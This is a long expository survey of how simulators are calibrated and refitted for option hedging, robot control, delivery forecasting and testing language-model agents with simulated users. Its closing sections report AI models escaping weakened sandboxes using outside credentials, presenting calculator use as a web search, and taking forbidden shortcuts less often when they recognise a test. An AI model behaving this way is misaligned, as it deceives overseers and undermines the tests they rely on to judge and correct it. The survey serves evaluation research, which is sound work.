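With so few test periods, developers often judge a simulator by how closely its paths resemble real ones. Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* that this can be misleading. Suppose a share starts at 100. In the simulator it always rises by 3 and then falls by 4, while in the market it always falls by 4 and then rises by 3. The daily moves have the same average, spread and product, and both paths end at 99. An ordinary call with a strike of 100 pays nothing in either case, but a lookback call that pays the highest price minus 100 pays 3 in the simulator and nothing in the market.

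Hashimoto and colleagues propose to measure what matters for hedging. Their compatibility gap is the largest difference between a policy's risk in the market and its risk in the simulator:

Γ = max over policies of |risk in the market − risk in the simulator|

The maximum covers all the policies that the training method can choose from. The gap therefore depends on the option, the trading costs and the type of network as well as on the simulator. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that

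extra risk of the trained policy ≤ learning error + 2Γ

Extra risk is the trained policy's market risk minus that of the best available policy. The learning error is how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the simulator.

The factor of 2 arises because the simulator can understate the trained policy's market risk by up to Γ and overstate the best market policy's by up to Γ. If Γ is 0.3 and the learning error is 0.1, the trained policy's market risk is at most 0.7 above the best possible.

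Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that matching a fixed list of statistics does not guarantee a small gap. Unless the statistics can reproduce the loss of every permitted policy, some markets and simulators agree on all of them and still have a positive gap.

The bound can be very loose. A simulator that adds 3 to every policy's loss has a gap of 3, but ranks all policies correctly. To check whether the gap is informative in practice, Hashimoto and colleagues used a Heston model as the market and a Black–Scholes model with 20% volatility as the simulator. They trained policies for 12 tasks, which combined ordinary and lookback calls with three strikes and two levels of trading costs. For a share that starts at 100, the results were:

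| Option | Compatibility gap | Extra risk after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls | 0.40 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Lookback calls | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.07 to 0.14 |

All 12 tasks used the same market and the same simulator, so the statistical similarity between the two cannot explain the differences between tasks. Tasks with larger gaps generally had more extra risk. The extra risk was much smaller than the bound of twice the gap, which confirms that the bound is a poor forecast of the loss. The experiment covered only two kinds of option, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

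Hashimoto and colleagues calibrated four simulators to Japan's Nikkei 225 index from 2018 to 2022: a Black–Scholes model, a model with jumps, a Heston model and a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate return series. They then trained three types of policy for four tasks and tested them on real prices from January 2023 to February 2026, without recalibrating. The neural simulator was more realistic than the Black–Scholes model on all eight statistics they measured, including the tails of returns and the persistence of large moves.

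The more realistic simulator gave a better hedge than the Black–Scholes model in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and task, and a worse one in the other four. Averaged over all 12, the neural simulator ranked first of the four models and the Black–Scholes model second. Realism therefore helped more often than not, a milder conclusion than the paper's emphasis suggests. But it did not reliably predict the better hedge, since the jump model was more realistic than the Black–Scholes model on most of the statistics and ranked last on average.

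A simple simulator can outperform a more complex one because it is easier to learn from. Policies trained on Black–Scholes paths had the smallest relative difference between their risk on the training paths and their risk on new paths from the same simulator. This advantage was smallest for the most flexible network. Moving to a more complex simulator may reduce the compatibility gap but increase the learning error.

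The rankings are uncertain because the 771 test days contain only 38 separate 20-day paths, and CVaR at the 95% level depends on about two of them. For both high-cost tasks, the best combination used the Black–Scholes simulator, but its average risk was only about 2% below that of the best combination with the neural simulator, so one different month could reverse the order. Hashimoto and colleagues repeated the training 50 times, which reduces the noise from training but adds no market history.

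A trading desk that recalibrates therefore can't conclude from a closer fit to recent prices alone that the new simulator will produce a better hedge. The desk can't calculate the compatibility gap, because nobody knows the market's true distribution. If its trades are too small to move prices, it can replay recorded prices to compare several policies' risk in the market with their risk in the old and new simulators. This checks the errors that matter for its own options, but it relies on the same few separate periods as any other test.

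## Refitted simulators for robots and supply chains

An engineer can return a robot to its starting position and repeat the same task 20 times in an afternoon, while a hedger may wait years for enough separate periods to compare two policies. But each attempt uses robot time and may damage the robot, so engineers often train policies in a simulator and save real attempts for calibration and testing.

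### Domain randomisation

In robotics, training in a randomised simulator is called domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. If the simulated images vary enough, the detector treats a real image as one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

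Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table. The simulator randomised 95 parameters, including masses, friction and the height of the table. Some ranges were very wide: the damping of each joint varied from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. The policy could not observe these values, but a network with memory could infer them from how the arm and the puck responded. The policies trained without any real data and then controlled the real arm:

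| Training | Success on the real robot | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised, network with memory | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, last eight states and actions as inputs | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped. The advantage of memory is less certain, since the difference between 25 successes out of 28 and 14 out of 20 could be due to chance. The policy with memory did just as well (91%) after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

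Leaving a mechanism out of the simulator was especially harmful. The success rate fell to 29% when the simulated time between actions never varied, and to 25% when the simulated sensors had no noise. Fixing the masses of the arm's parts at their default values reduced the rate only to 64%.

The masses and friction stay constant during each simulated attempt, as in the static randomisation that Mueller and colleagues criticise. This probably does little harm when an attempt lasts a few seconds. For parameters that change during use, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends redrawing each one as often as it changes in reality. For example, sensor noise changes with every reading, while an object's mass stays fixed during an attempt.

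### Running, refitting and retraining

Varying simulator parameters over very wide ranges can make a task impossible to learn. In *Closing the Sim-to-RealLoop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer while the cabinet's position varied. The robot succeeded when the position had a standard deviation of 2 cm, but with wider variation it reached the handle and did not open the drawer. In another task, wide ranges produced pegs too large for their holes.

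Chebotar and colleagues therefore start with a narrow distribution of parameters and let real attempts move it. Their method, SimOpt, repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy in simulators whose parameters come from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy on the real robot three times and record the joint angles and the position of the object.
3. Run the same policy in simulation with 9,600 random sets of parameters. Score each set by how far the simulated record differs from the real one.
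4. Shift the distribution towards the sets with the smallest differences. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same real records.
5. Retrain the policy with the new distribution and return to step 2.

If p is the current distribution of parameters, the new distribution q solves

minimise E_q[difference between simulated and real records], subject to D(q ‖ p) ≤ ε

where D is relative entropy. Feng and colleagues used the same measure to score the risk of refitting an option model, but here it limits the size of the refit. With ε = 1, the value for the peg task, the mean of a parameter can move by at most 1.4 standard deviations per update if its spread stays the same. The limit is necessary because all the records come from the old policy, which may behave erratically under very different parameters.

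One real task was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a sloping hole. Each round took three real attempts and about seven minutes of training on a cluster of 64 graphics processors. The first policy missed the hole. After two refits and six real attempts in total, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the other task, the first policy pushed one finger too hard against a drawer handle, which forced the gripper open. After one refit, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials. This is a strong result for three real attempts, although by a standard calculation in *Physical AI*, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

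After the first round, starting from the previous policy's weights also cut training in the simulated drawer task from 200 iterations to 10. If hedging networks gained as much from their old weights, the 250,000 training runs that deterred Mueller and colleagues from retraining daily would take as much computation as about 12,500 full runs.

### Errors that no parameter can correct

A simulator refitted to one policy's attempts may remain wrong about movements the policy never makes. Retraining changes the policy, so the next round may reveal some of these errors, but it is not guaranteed to. Different parameter values can also produce almost the same movement. Chebotar and colleagues found that the fitted flexibility and damping of the robot's joints were correlated, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. The parameters of the Heston model can offset each other in the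 same way.

*Physical AI* illustrates misspecification with a hypothetical fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers. At one site, the robots grip the handle correctly but the drawer sticks, while the simulated drawer opens easily. Measurements of the pulling force reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator lacks. The engineers have to add both mechanisms to the simulator before they can fit the strength of each, retrain the policy and test it on other drawers. Adjusting the friction of the old simulated drawer might reproduce the average force, but not a catch that holds and then suddenly lets go.

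Engineers can also let a neural network learn the correction. In ASAP, a method the monograph describes, a humanoid robot first runs a policy trained in simulation. A network then learns what to add to each simulated action so that the simulated movement matches the robot's recorded movement. The policy is then trained again in the corrected simulator. Robots trained with ASAP followed agile movements more accurately than those trained with system identification or domain randomisation. However, the network can learn to correct for an unrelated error, such as a badly calibrated sensor, so engineers need to test it at speeds and loads outside its training data.

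### Refitting after a fault

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, combine both kinds of correction and apply them while the robot is working. They write the robot's motion as

next state = simulator(state, action; parameters) + residual(state, action) + noise

For a small wheeled robot, the simulator has 13 parameters, including the masses, friction and damping of the wheels. The residual covers effects that the simulator leaves out. The method also corrects the robot's map of the ground, a grid of 128 by 128 heights that its sensors measure imperfectly.

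Before deployment, a network learns to infer the parameters, the residual and the map errors from two seconds of driving. It trains on a million simulated records for which these values are known. It returns a distribution over the values, because several combinations may fit the same record.

A second network, the detector, compares the latest two seconds of data with a reference record from normal operation. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than in 99% of simulated comparisons under normal operation. The computer then draws many possible worlds from the inferred distribution and briefly retrains the policy in all of them, which takes 0.2 seconds. Updating the inference network takes another 1.75 seconds, during which the robot keeps driving.

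If the inferred distribution is very wide, the policy has trouble learning, as in the drawer task. With very low friction the simulated robot slides, and with very high friction it gets stuck. A third network therefore moves each draw x towards the average draw μ:

adjusted draw = μ + g (x − μ), with g between 0 and 1

If the average friction is 0.4 and one draw is 0.1, g = 0.5 changes that draw to 0.25. Each parameter has its own g, so training can keep the uncertainty about friction while reducing the uncertainty about the terrain.

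In the field tests, which a companion paper, *Neural Fidelity Calibration* (2026), also reports, the robot had a broken front-left axle. It had to drive a figure-eight course without rolling over or needing help. Every method completed every lap on laboratory floors. On snow, mud and wet grass, each method made 27 runs:

| Method | Laps completed | Distance driven / length of course | Orientation jerk (rad/s³) |
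|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on real driving data only | 26% | 3.7 | 27.0 |
| Refitting the parameters only | 52% | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Refitting parameters, residual and map | 70% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Conventional planner without learning | 30% | 3.6 | 41.9 |

The robot completed 19 laps with the full method and seven with retraining on real data, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The gain from modelling what the simulator omits is less certain, because the robot completed 14 laps without it, and that difference could be due to chance. But the robot also moved much more smoothly with the full method, as measured by orientation jerk, which is how abruptly its rotation changes. In simulation, the residual and map corrections raised normalised return in all ten combinations of robot and terrain, by amounts ranging from 0.03 for a humanoid to 0.34 for a four-legged robot.

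The refit also located the fault. The inferred damping of the front-left wheel averaged zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely.

### Refitting on a schedule or after an alarm

A trading desk that recalibrates every morning follows a fixed schedule. If a sudden change can occur at any time, hourly refits catch it after 30 minutes on average. Refitting the robot's simulator after every two-second record would catch it much sooner, but would take 1,800 refits an hour, nearly all of them unnecessary.

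An alarm avoids most of this work. In simulated tests on rough ground, Yu and Liu's detector caught 80% of the abnormal records and wrongly flagged 7% of the normal ones. If these errors were independent, the detector would take 1.25 records, or 2.5 seconds, on average to catch a fault, and would trigger about 126 unnecessary refits an hour on a healthy robot. On flat ground, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 1%, which amounts to 18 unnecessary refits an hour. In the field, it caught every abnormal record, but the robot's axle was broken in every test, so these tests could not measure false alarms.

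This approach handles slow changes poorly. Yu and Liu acknowledge that wear develops too gradually to produce a clear difference between two short records, so their method accounts for it only when engineers refit everything after the mission. They did not compare the alarm with scheduled refits. It seems sensible to use regular refits for wear and an alarm for sudden faults.

A trading desk could likewise refit weekly, with an extra refit after an unusually large market move. Daily refits hardly improved on weekly ones in Feng and colleagues' tests, so this schedule might achieve most of the benefit of daily refits with less work, although none of the studies described here has tested it. It would save the most work for a neural hedge, which needs retraining after each refit.

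Yu and Liu point out that the changes quick retraining makes to the policy persist, so the robot doesn't automatically recover its earlier behaviour when it leaves the snow. They suggest storing a policy for each set of conditions and choosing between them.

### Forecasting deliveries under a new ordering policy

A retailer that introduces a new ordering policy lacks a different kind of data. It needs to know how many goods will reach its warehouses in the coming weeks, but all past deliveries came from orders placed under the old policy. The vending machines of Parikh and colleagues present the same problem, because the records cover only the results of earlier decisions.

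Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, used a simulator to fill this gap. The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, assuming that the orders do not affect them. It then calculates what stock would have been under the new policy:

sales = the smaller of demand and available stock

stock at the end of the week = stock at the start + deliveries − sales

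The retailer controls the total volume of deliveries by assigning an internal cost to each incoming unit, and the ordering policy orders less when this cost is high. Wang and colleagues simulated the new policy under many sequences of costs and trained a network to forecast the resulting deliveries. They did not change the ordering policy.

They then compared this forecaster with one of the same design trained on real data from before the deployment. The first study covered about 20,000 products for a year and the second about 100,000 products for three months, each with a different new policy. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual deliveries:

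| Study and training data | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, simulator | 13.3 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| First study, old policy's data | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Second study, simulator | 12.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Second study, old policy's data | 25.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 25.2 |

In the first study, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of each average. In the second, the simulator cut the error by roughly half or more. Wang and colleagues think the new policy may have differed more from the old one in the second study, which would make the old data less useful. However, the second study has only about 13 weekly forecasts, and successive forecasts cover some of the same weeks.

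In the first study, real orders for individual products were typically about 70% as large as simulated ones, and the simulated orders explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real ones. One possible reason is that operational limits changed some orders after the policy had placed them. The errors partly cancelled out in the total, so when the simulator was given the actual demand and delivery times, it predicted total weekly deliveries with an error of about 13%. A trading desk that needs an accurate hedge for one option cannot rely on errors cancelling out.

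The first study assigned products to the new policy at random, so Wang and colleagues could test the assumption that orders don't affect demand or delivery times. Both differed slightly but significantly between the two groups of products, so the assumption holds only approximately. Hedgers who replay market prices similarly assume that their trades don't affect those prices, but they rarely have a randomized experiment to test this.

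Early real observations improved some forecasts further. After four weeks, Wang and colleagues began to correct each forecast with

corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

and refitted a and b every week to all the results so far. If deliveries were always 10% below the forecast, for example, b would settle near 0.9. The largest improvement was in the second study's three-week forecast, where the error fell from 9.4% to 6.9%, but not every forecast improved. This correction changes the forecaster's output and leaves the simulator as it was, so a few weeks of data are enough to fit it. It cannot teach the forecaster a new response to the internal cost. Wang and colleagues also do not report how well the same correction would have worked for the second study's forecaster based on old data, which had much more error to remove.

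### The case for learning after deployment

In all these examples, engineers use real data to improve a simulator or a forecast. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that a deployed policy should instead keep learning from its own results. They limit the argument to cases where the available data and computing power are not enough to find the best policy, but the system still receives a reliable measure of success. For example, a coding assistant can record whether programmers accept its suggestions.

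They give four reasons why such a policy should never stop learning. Its own actions change its surroundings, and the surroundings also change by themselves. The operator's goals may change, and the policy will meet situations that did not occur in training. If engineers retrain the policy only when its performance becomes unacceptable, its performance declines between retrainings, and the operator gets worse results than continual learning would have given.

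Behdin and colleagues give impressive commercial examples. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers and passengers learn continually from completed matches. This allowed drivers to complete millions more rides a year and added more than $30 million in annual revenue. Each match moves a driver and so affects later matches, which makes it hard to prepare the policy fully in advance. Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool, handles over 400 million requests a day and gets an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

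The Cursor example supports frequent retraining as much as continual learning, because the company still collects data, trains a model and releases it in separate steps. Suppose performance falls by one point a week. The average loss is five points with retraining every ten weeks, half a point with weekly retraining, and almost nothing with updates every two hours. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the system decides when to retrain. By this standard, Yu and Liu's robot is already a continual learner, even though it learns in a simulator.

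A simulator is especially useful when real feedback is scarce. Yu and Liu's robot did far better in the snow and mud after learning in the refitted simulator than after learning only from real driving. *Physical AI* describes a similar result for VLAW, a method that uses real attempts to refine a learned simulator and then trains the policy on simulated attempts. VLAW raised success by 11.6% over training the policy directly on the successful attempts from the same real data. A hedger also has few separate results, so its position is much closer to the robot's than to Cursor's.

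Continual learning also makes a policy harder to test, because the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes unsafe too as its surroundings change. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Lyft alternated between policies in normal operation to measure the effect of the new one before releasing it worldwide.

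### Adapting to a machine that needs repair

A robot's sensors can fail too. A hard knock may shift a joint sensor's readings by a constant amount, or a sensor may stop working and return only zeros. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts its network weights at every time step to adapt to such faults before the task ends.

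Retraining a robot's policy may keep the robot working, but it may also hide a fault. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. If a camera has come loose, engineers should fix and recalibrate it. But if the robot sees a new type of bottle cap correctly and repeatedly fails to open it, more training may be the right response.

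Suppose a gripper needs to squeeze an object with a force of 10 newtons, its motor can produce 15, and its rubber pads lose 1% of their friction every week. A fixed policy that squeezes with 11 newtons starts to drop objects in the tenth week, and someone inspects the gripper. A policy that keeps adapting squeezes harder each week and works well for 40 weeks. Then the motor reaches its limit and the robot starts dropping objects, although its success rate had not fallen in the months before.

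The monograph offers this as an engineering argument and reports no experiment on it. The argument allows for adaptation, but engineers need to track what the policy is adapting to. This is easier when they refit a simulator than when they change the policy directly, because an engineer could watch the pads' fitted friction fall week by week and set a limit for replacing them. Yu and Liu's robot likewise kept driving while its fitted parameters pointed to the broken wheel. However, Yu and Liu caution that a short record may not determine the parameters uniquely, so an unusual value is a reason to inspect the machine rather than proof of a fault.

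The monograph recommends testing a retrained policy on a few robots, while the others keep the old one, before giving it to the whole fleet. The engineers should set the success criteria beforehand and report results separately for each hardware version, since a better average can hide a decline on one type of gripper. They also need to use new attempts for the test, because a simulator will naturally match the attempts used to fit it.

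## Language-model agents trained and tested with simulated users

An agent that handles refunds or flight changes needs a user to talk to during training and testing. Such agents are built on language models, neural networks that generate text, and they call software tools to look up an order or change a booking. Conversations with real people are slow and expensive to arrange, so developers often have a second language model play the user.

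### What a company can refit from its records

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the simulated user gets written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets the company's rules and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, a checker compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for required information. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. A developer who trains an agent in such an environment can use this score as the reward.

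A company that has deployed an agent can refit some of these parts to its records:

| Part | What the records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Requests that people made | Requests they will make of a more capable agent |
| Simulated user | Replies to the old agent | Replies to anything the old agent never said |
| Tools | Past calls and their results | Results of calls the old agent never made |
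| Checker | Complaints and ratings, if users gave any | The correct outcome |

The gaps in the second and third rows are the usual limits of on-policy data. The gap in the fourth row concerns how to judge outcomes. A hedger can use a formula to calculate any hedge's profit and loss from share prices, but a record of a conversation in which the agent refunded an order doesn't show whether the refund was the right outcome. Someone has to define success, and collecting newer conversations won't correct a bad definition.

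### The same tasks with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated user in τ-bench with 451 people. The agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.2), the tasks and the checker stayed the same. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the user in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, at up to 77.8%.

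The gap of 14 points is for the most favourable of the simulators, so it overstates the typical error. A fairer measure sorts the tasks into groups by difficulty and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulated users − success with people|

This error was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o played the user and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did. It was 8.1 points between the groups of participants. Much of that difference is probably chance, since each group held only one conversation per task. By this measure, the best simulated users were almost as close to people as one group of people was to another.

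Their behaviour was much less realistic. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, although they did not test how much each habit raises the agent's success rate.

In a smaller study, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They first ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each shop task with a simulated user. They then chose three tasks from each of six success levels, from no successes in five runs to five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With about 220 participants in the United States, who did four tasks each, it was 45.2%. These averages are close because larger errors partly cancelled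 out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from the way the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Such bad luck can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but three tasks per level is a small sample.

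Seshadri and colleagues also found that the calibration error varies between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant. A simulator that fits the average user can therefore be wrong for a particular group, and it can become less accurate overall if the mix of users changes. The measured success rate also depends on which language model simulates the user. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the same agent's success rate across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

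Both studies tested finished agents. An agent trained with simulated users might come to depend on getting every detail in the first message, and the gap could then be larger than these figures suggest.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Four of the 31 models in Zhou and colleagues' study were specialised models that their developers had trained further to simulate users or behave more like humans. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 on an index that combined the calibration error, the users' ratings of the agent and four aspects of behaviour. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, a general-purpose model, scored 76.0, and the specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Small size doesn't fully explain their scores, because a general-purpose model with about seven billion parameters, similar in size to most of them,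 scored 69.5. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

None of this shows what would happen if a company fitted a simulated user to its own customers' conversations. Zhou and colleagues used their human conversations only for testing, because a model trained on them would have had an unfair advantage. They recommend fitting to one set of conversations and testing on different people and tasks, but leave this to future work.

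Zhou and colleagues also tried a simpler correction on 50 tasks, a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Some evidence suggests that better information about users helps in other settings. Zhou and colleagues report that *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found that simulators given user profiles agreed better with human evaluations, though earlier work of this kind mainly covers chat and not agents that use tools.

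### When the checker and the user disagree

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker had failed and in 67% of those it had passed. They judged the other 33% of passed conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. The checker's score therefore barely predicted the user's opinion. With an overall pass rate of 63.6%, these figures imply that the checker and the user disagreed in nearly half of all conversations.

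Both a person playing a customer and the checker can misjudge an agent. The person may believe an agent that wrongly reports a refund, a mistake the database would show. The checker fails an agent that solves the problem in an acceptable way the checker's designers did not foresee, and later audits found errors in some of the τ-bench tasks.

A developer could instead ask the simulated user to rate the agent. When GPT-5.1 did this, it rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall quality. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings could reward an agent for qualities that real users don't see in it.

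### Tests rebuilt from recent conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model with real user messages instead of simulated users. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rate of each kind is the forecast for the new model after release, when the researchers apply the same checks to real traffic.

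OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests forecasts of how often a model will show a given behavior, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although those forecasts included a software update made after the release. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

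The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's older test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall as the new method, and Williams and colleagues found no significant advantage for their method. The method's forecasts were closer than this assumption for eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change that much, so the overall comparison is more relevant.

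The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This splits each error into two factors:

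forecast / actual rate = (rate on new conversations / actual rate) × (forecast / rate on new conversations)

where "rate on new conversations" is the simulated rate in this second run. The first factor measures how far the test environment differs from the real product. The second measures the effect of using the previous model's conversations. Fresher conversations can reduce only the second. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so newer data would not have prevented the worst miss. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference between the software used for the test and for the product, which they have since corrected.

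Newer data may still help with ordinary errors. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. But WildChat also had different users, who had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. This suggests using only the latest conversations, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, which could have caused some of the variation.

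None of these studies tests periodic refitting. The researchers drew new conversations for each release, but did not compare a test rebuilt regularly, such as every month, with one left unchanged. They also did not retrain an agent in the rebuilt environment, so they measured the accuracy of forecasts, not whether retraining would improve an agent.

### What the filtered records leave out

Before the analysis, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying details. It used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, and any use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or other companies' software that calls the models directly. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files.

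The actual rates after release come from the same filtered traffic, so the median error of 1.5 is weak evidence about, for example, an agent that reads a company's contracts. Rare failures are also hard to find, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Testing agents that use tools requires more than the text of a past conversation, because a new model may open a different file or send a different command. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems would be dangerous, so in a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, another language model produced the tools' responses. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated record and asked which was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing,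 when the tool simulator was given the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

### Agents that recognise a test

A hedging network may receive different prices in a simulator and in a market, but it cannot recognise that it is being tested and hedge more carefully as a result. A language-model agent can recognise that its surroundings look artificial and act differently, so its behaviour in a test may be misleading even if the tasks, tools and users' requests are exactly right. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of behavioural tests of its models.

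In a recent example, Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area for running software. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic cautions that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

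Counting voiced suspicions can miss some cases, since Anthropic had noted that awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized" in the earlier Mythos 5. The company therefore also examined the models' internal activity. In 43% of the test conversations with Mythos 5.2, a judging model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

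A small experiment measured how Claude Fable 5.2's behaviour changed when it was told that its task was part of a benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

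These results are very tentative, according to the post. They come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the model learns about the test from the added line, whereas in practice it would have to notice for itself. Still, they show how large the error could be. Suppose an agent cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 20.5%, while the rate in real use is 34%. Running more of the same tests would reduce the sampling error but not this gap.

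Retraining can make this worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, compares an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. The share of cases with signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer who retrains an agent therefore can't assume that a test is as informative for the new version as it was for the old one.

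Tests rebuilt from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise than conventional tests. Asked to classify records, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of Williams and colleagues' simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests. Its written reasoning addressed how it was being monitored or scored in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% to 76% of records from conventional alignment tests. These results are for an older model that had to write only the next reply, and a model better at recognising tests might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.
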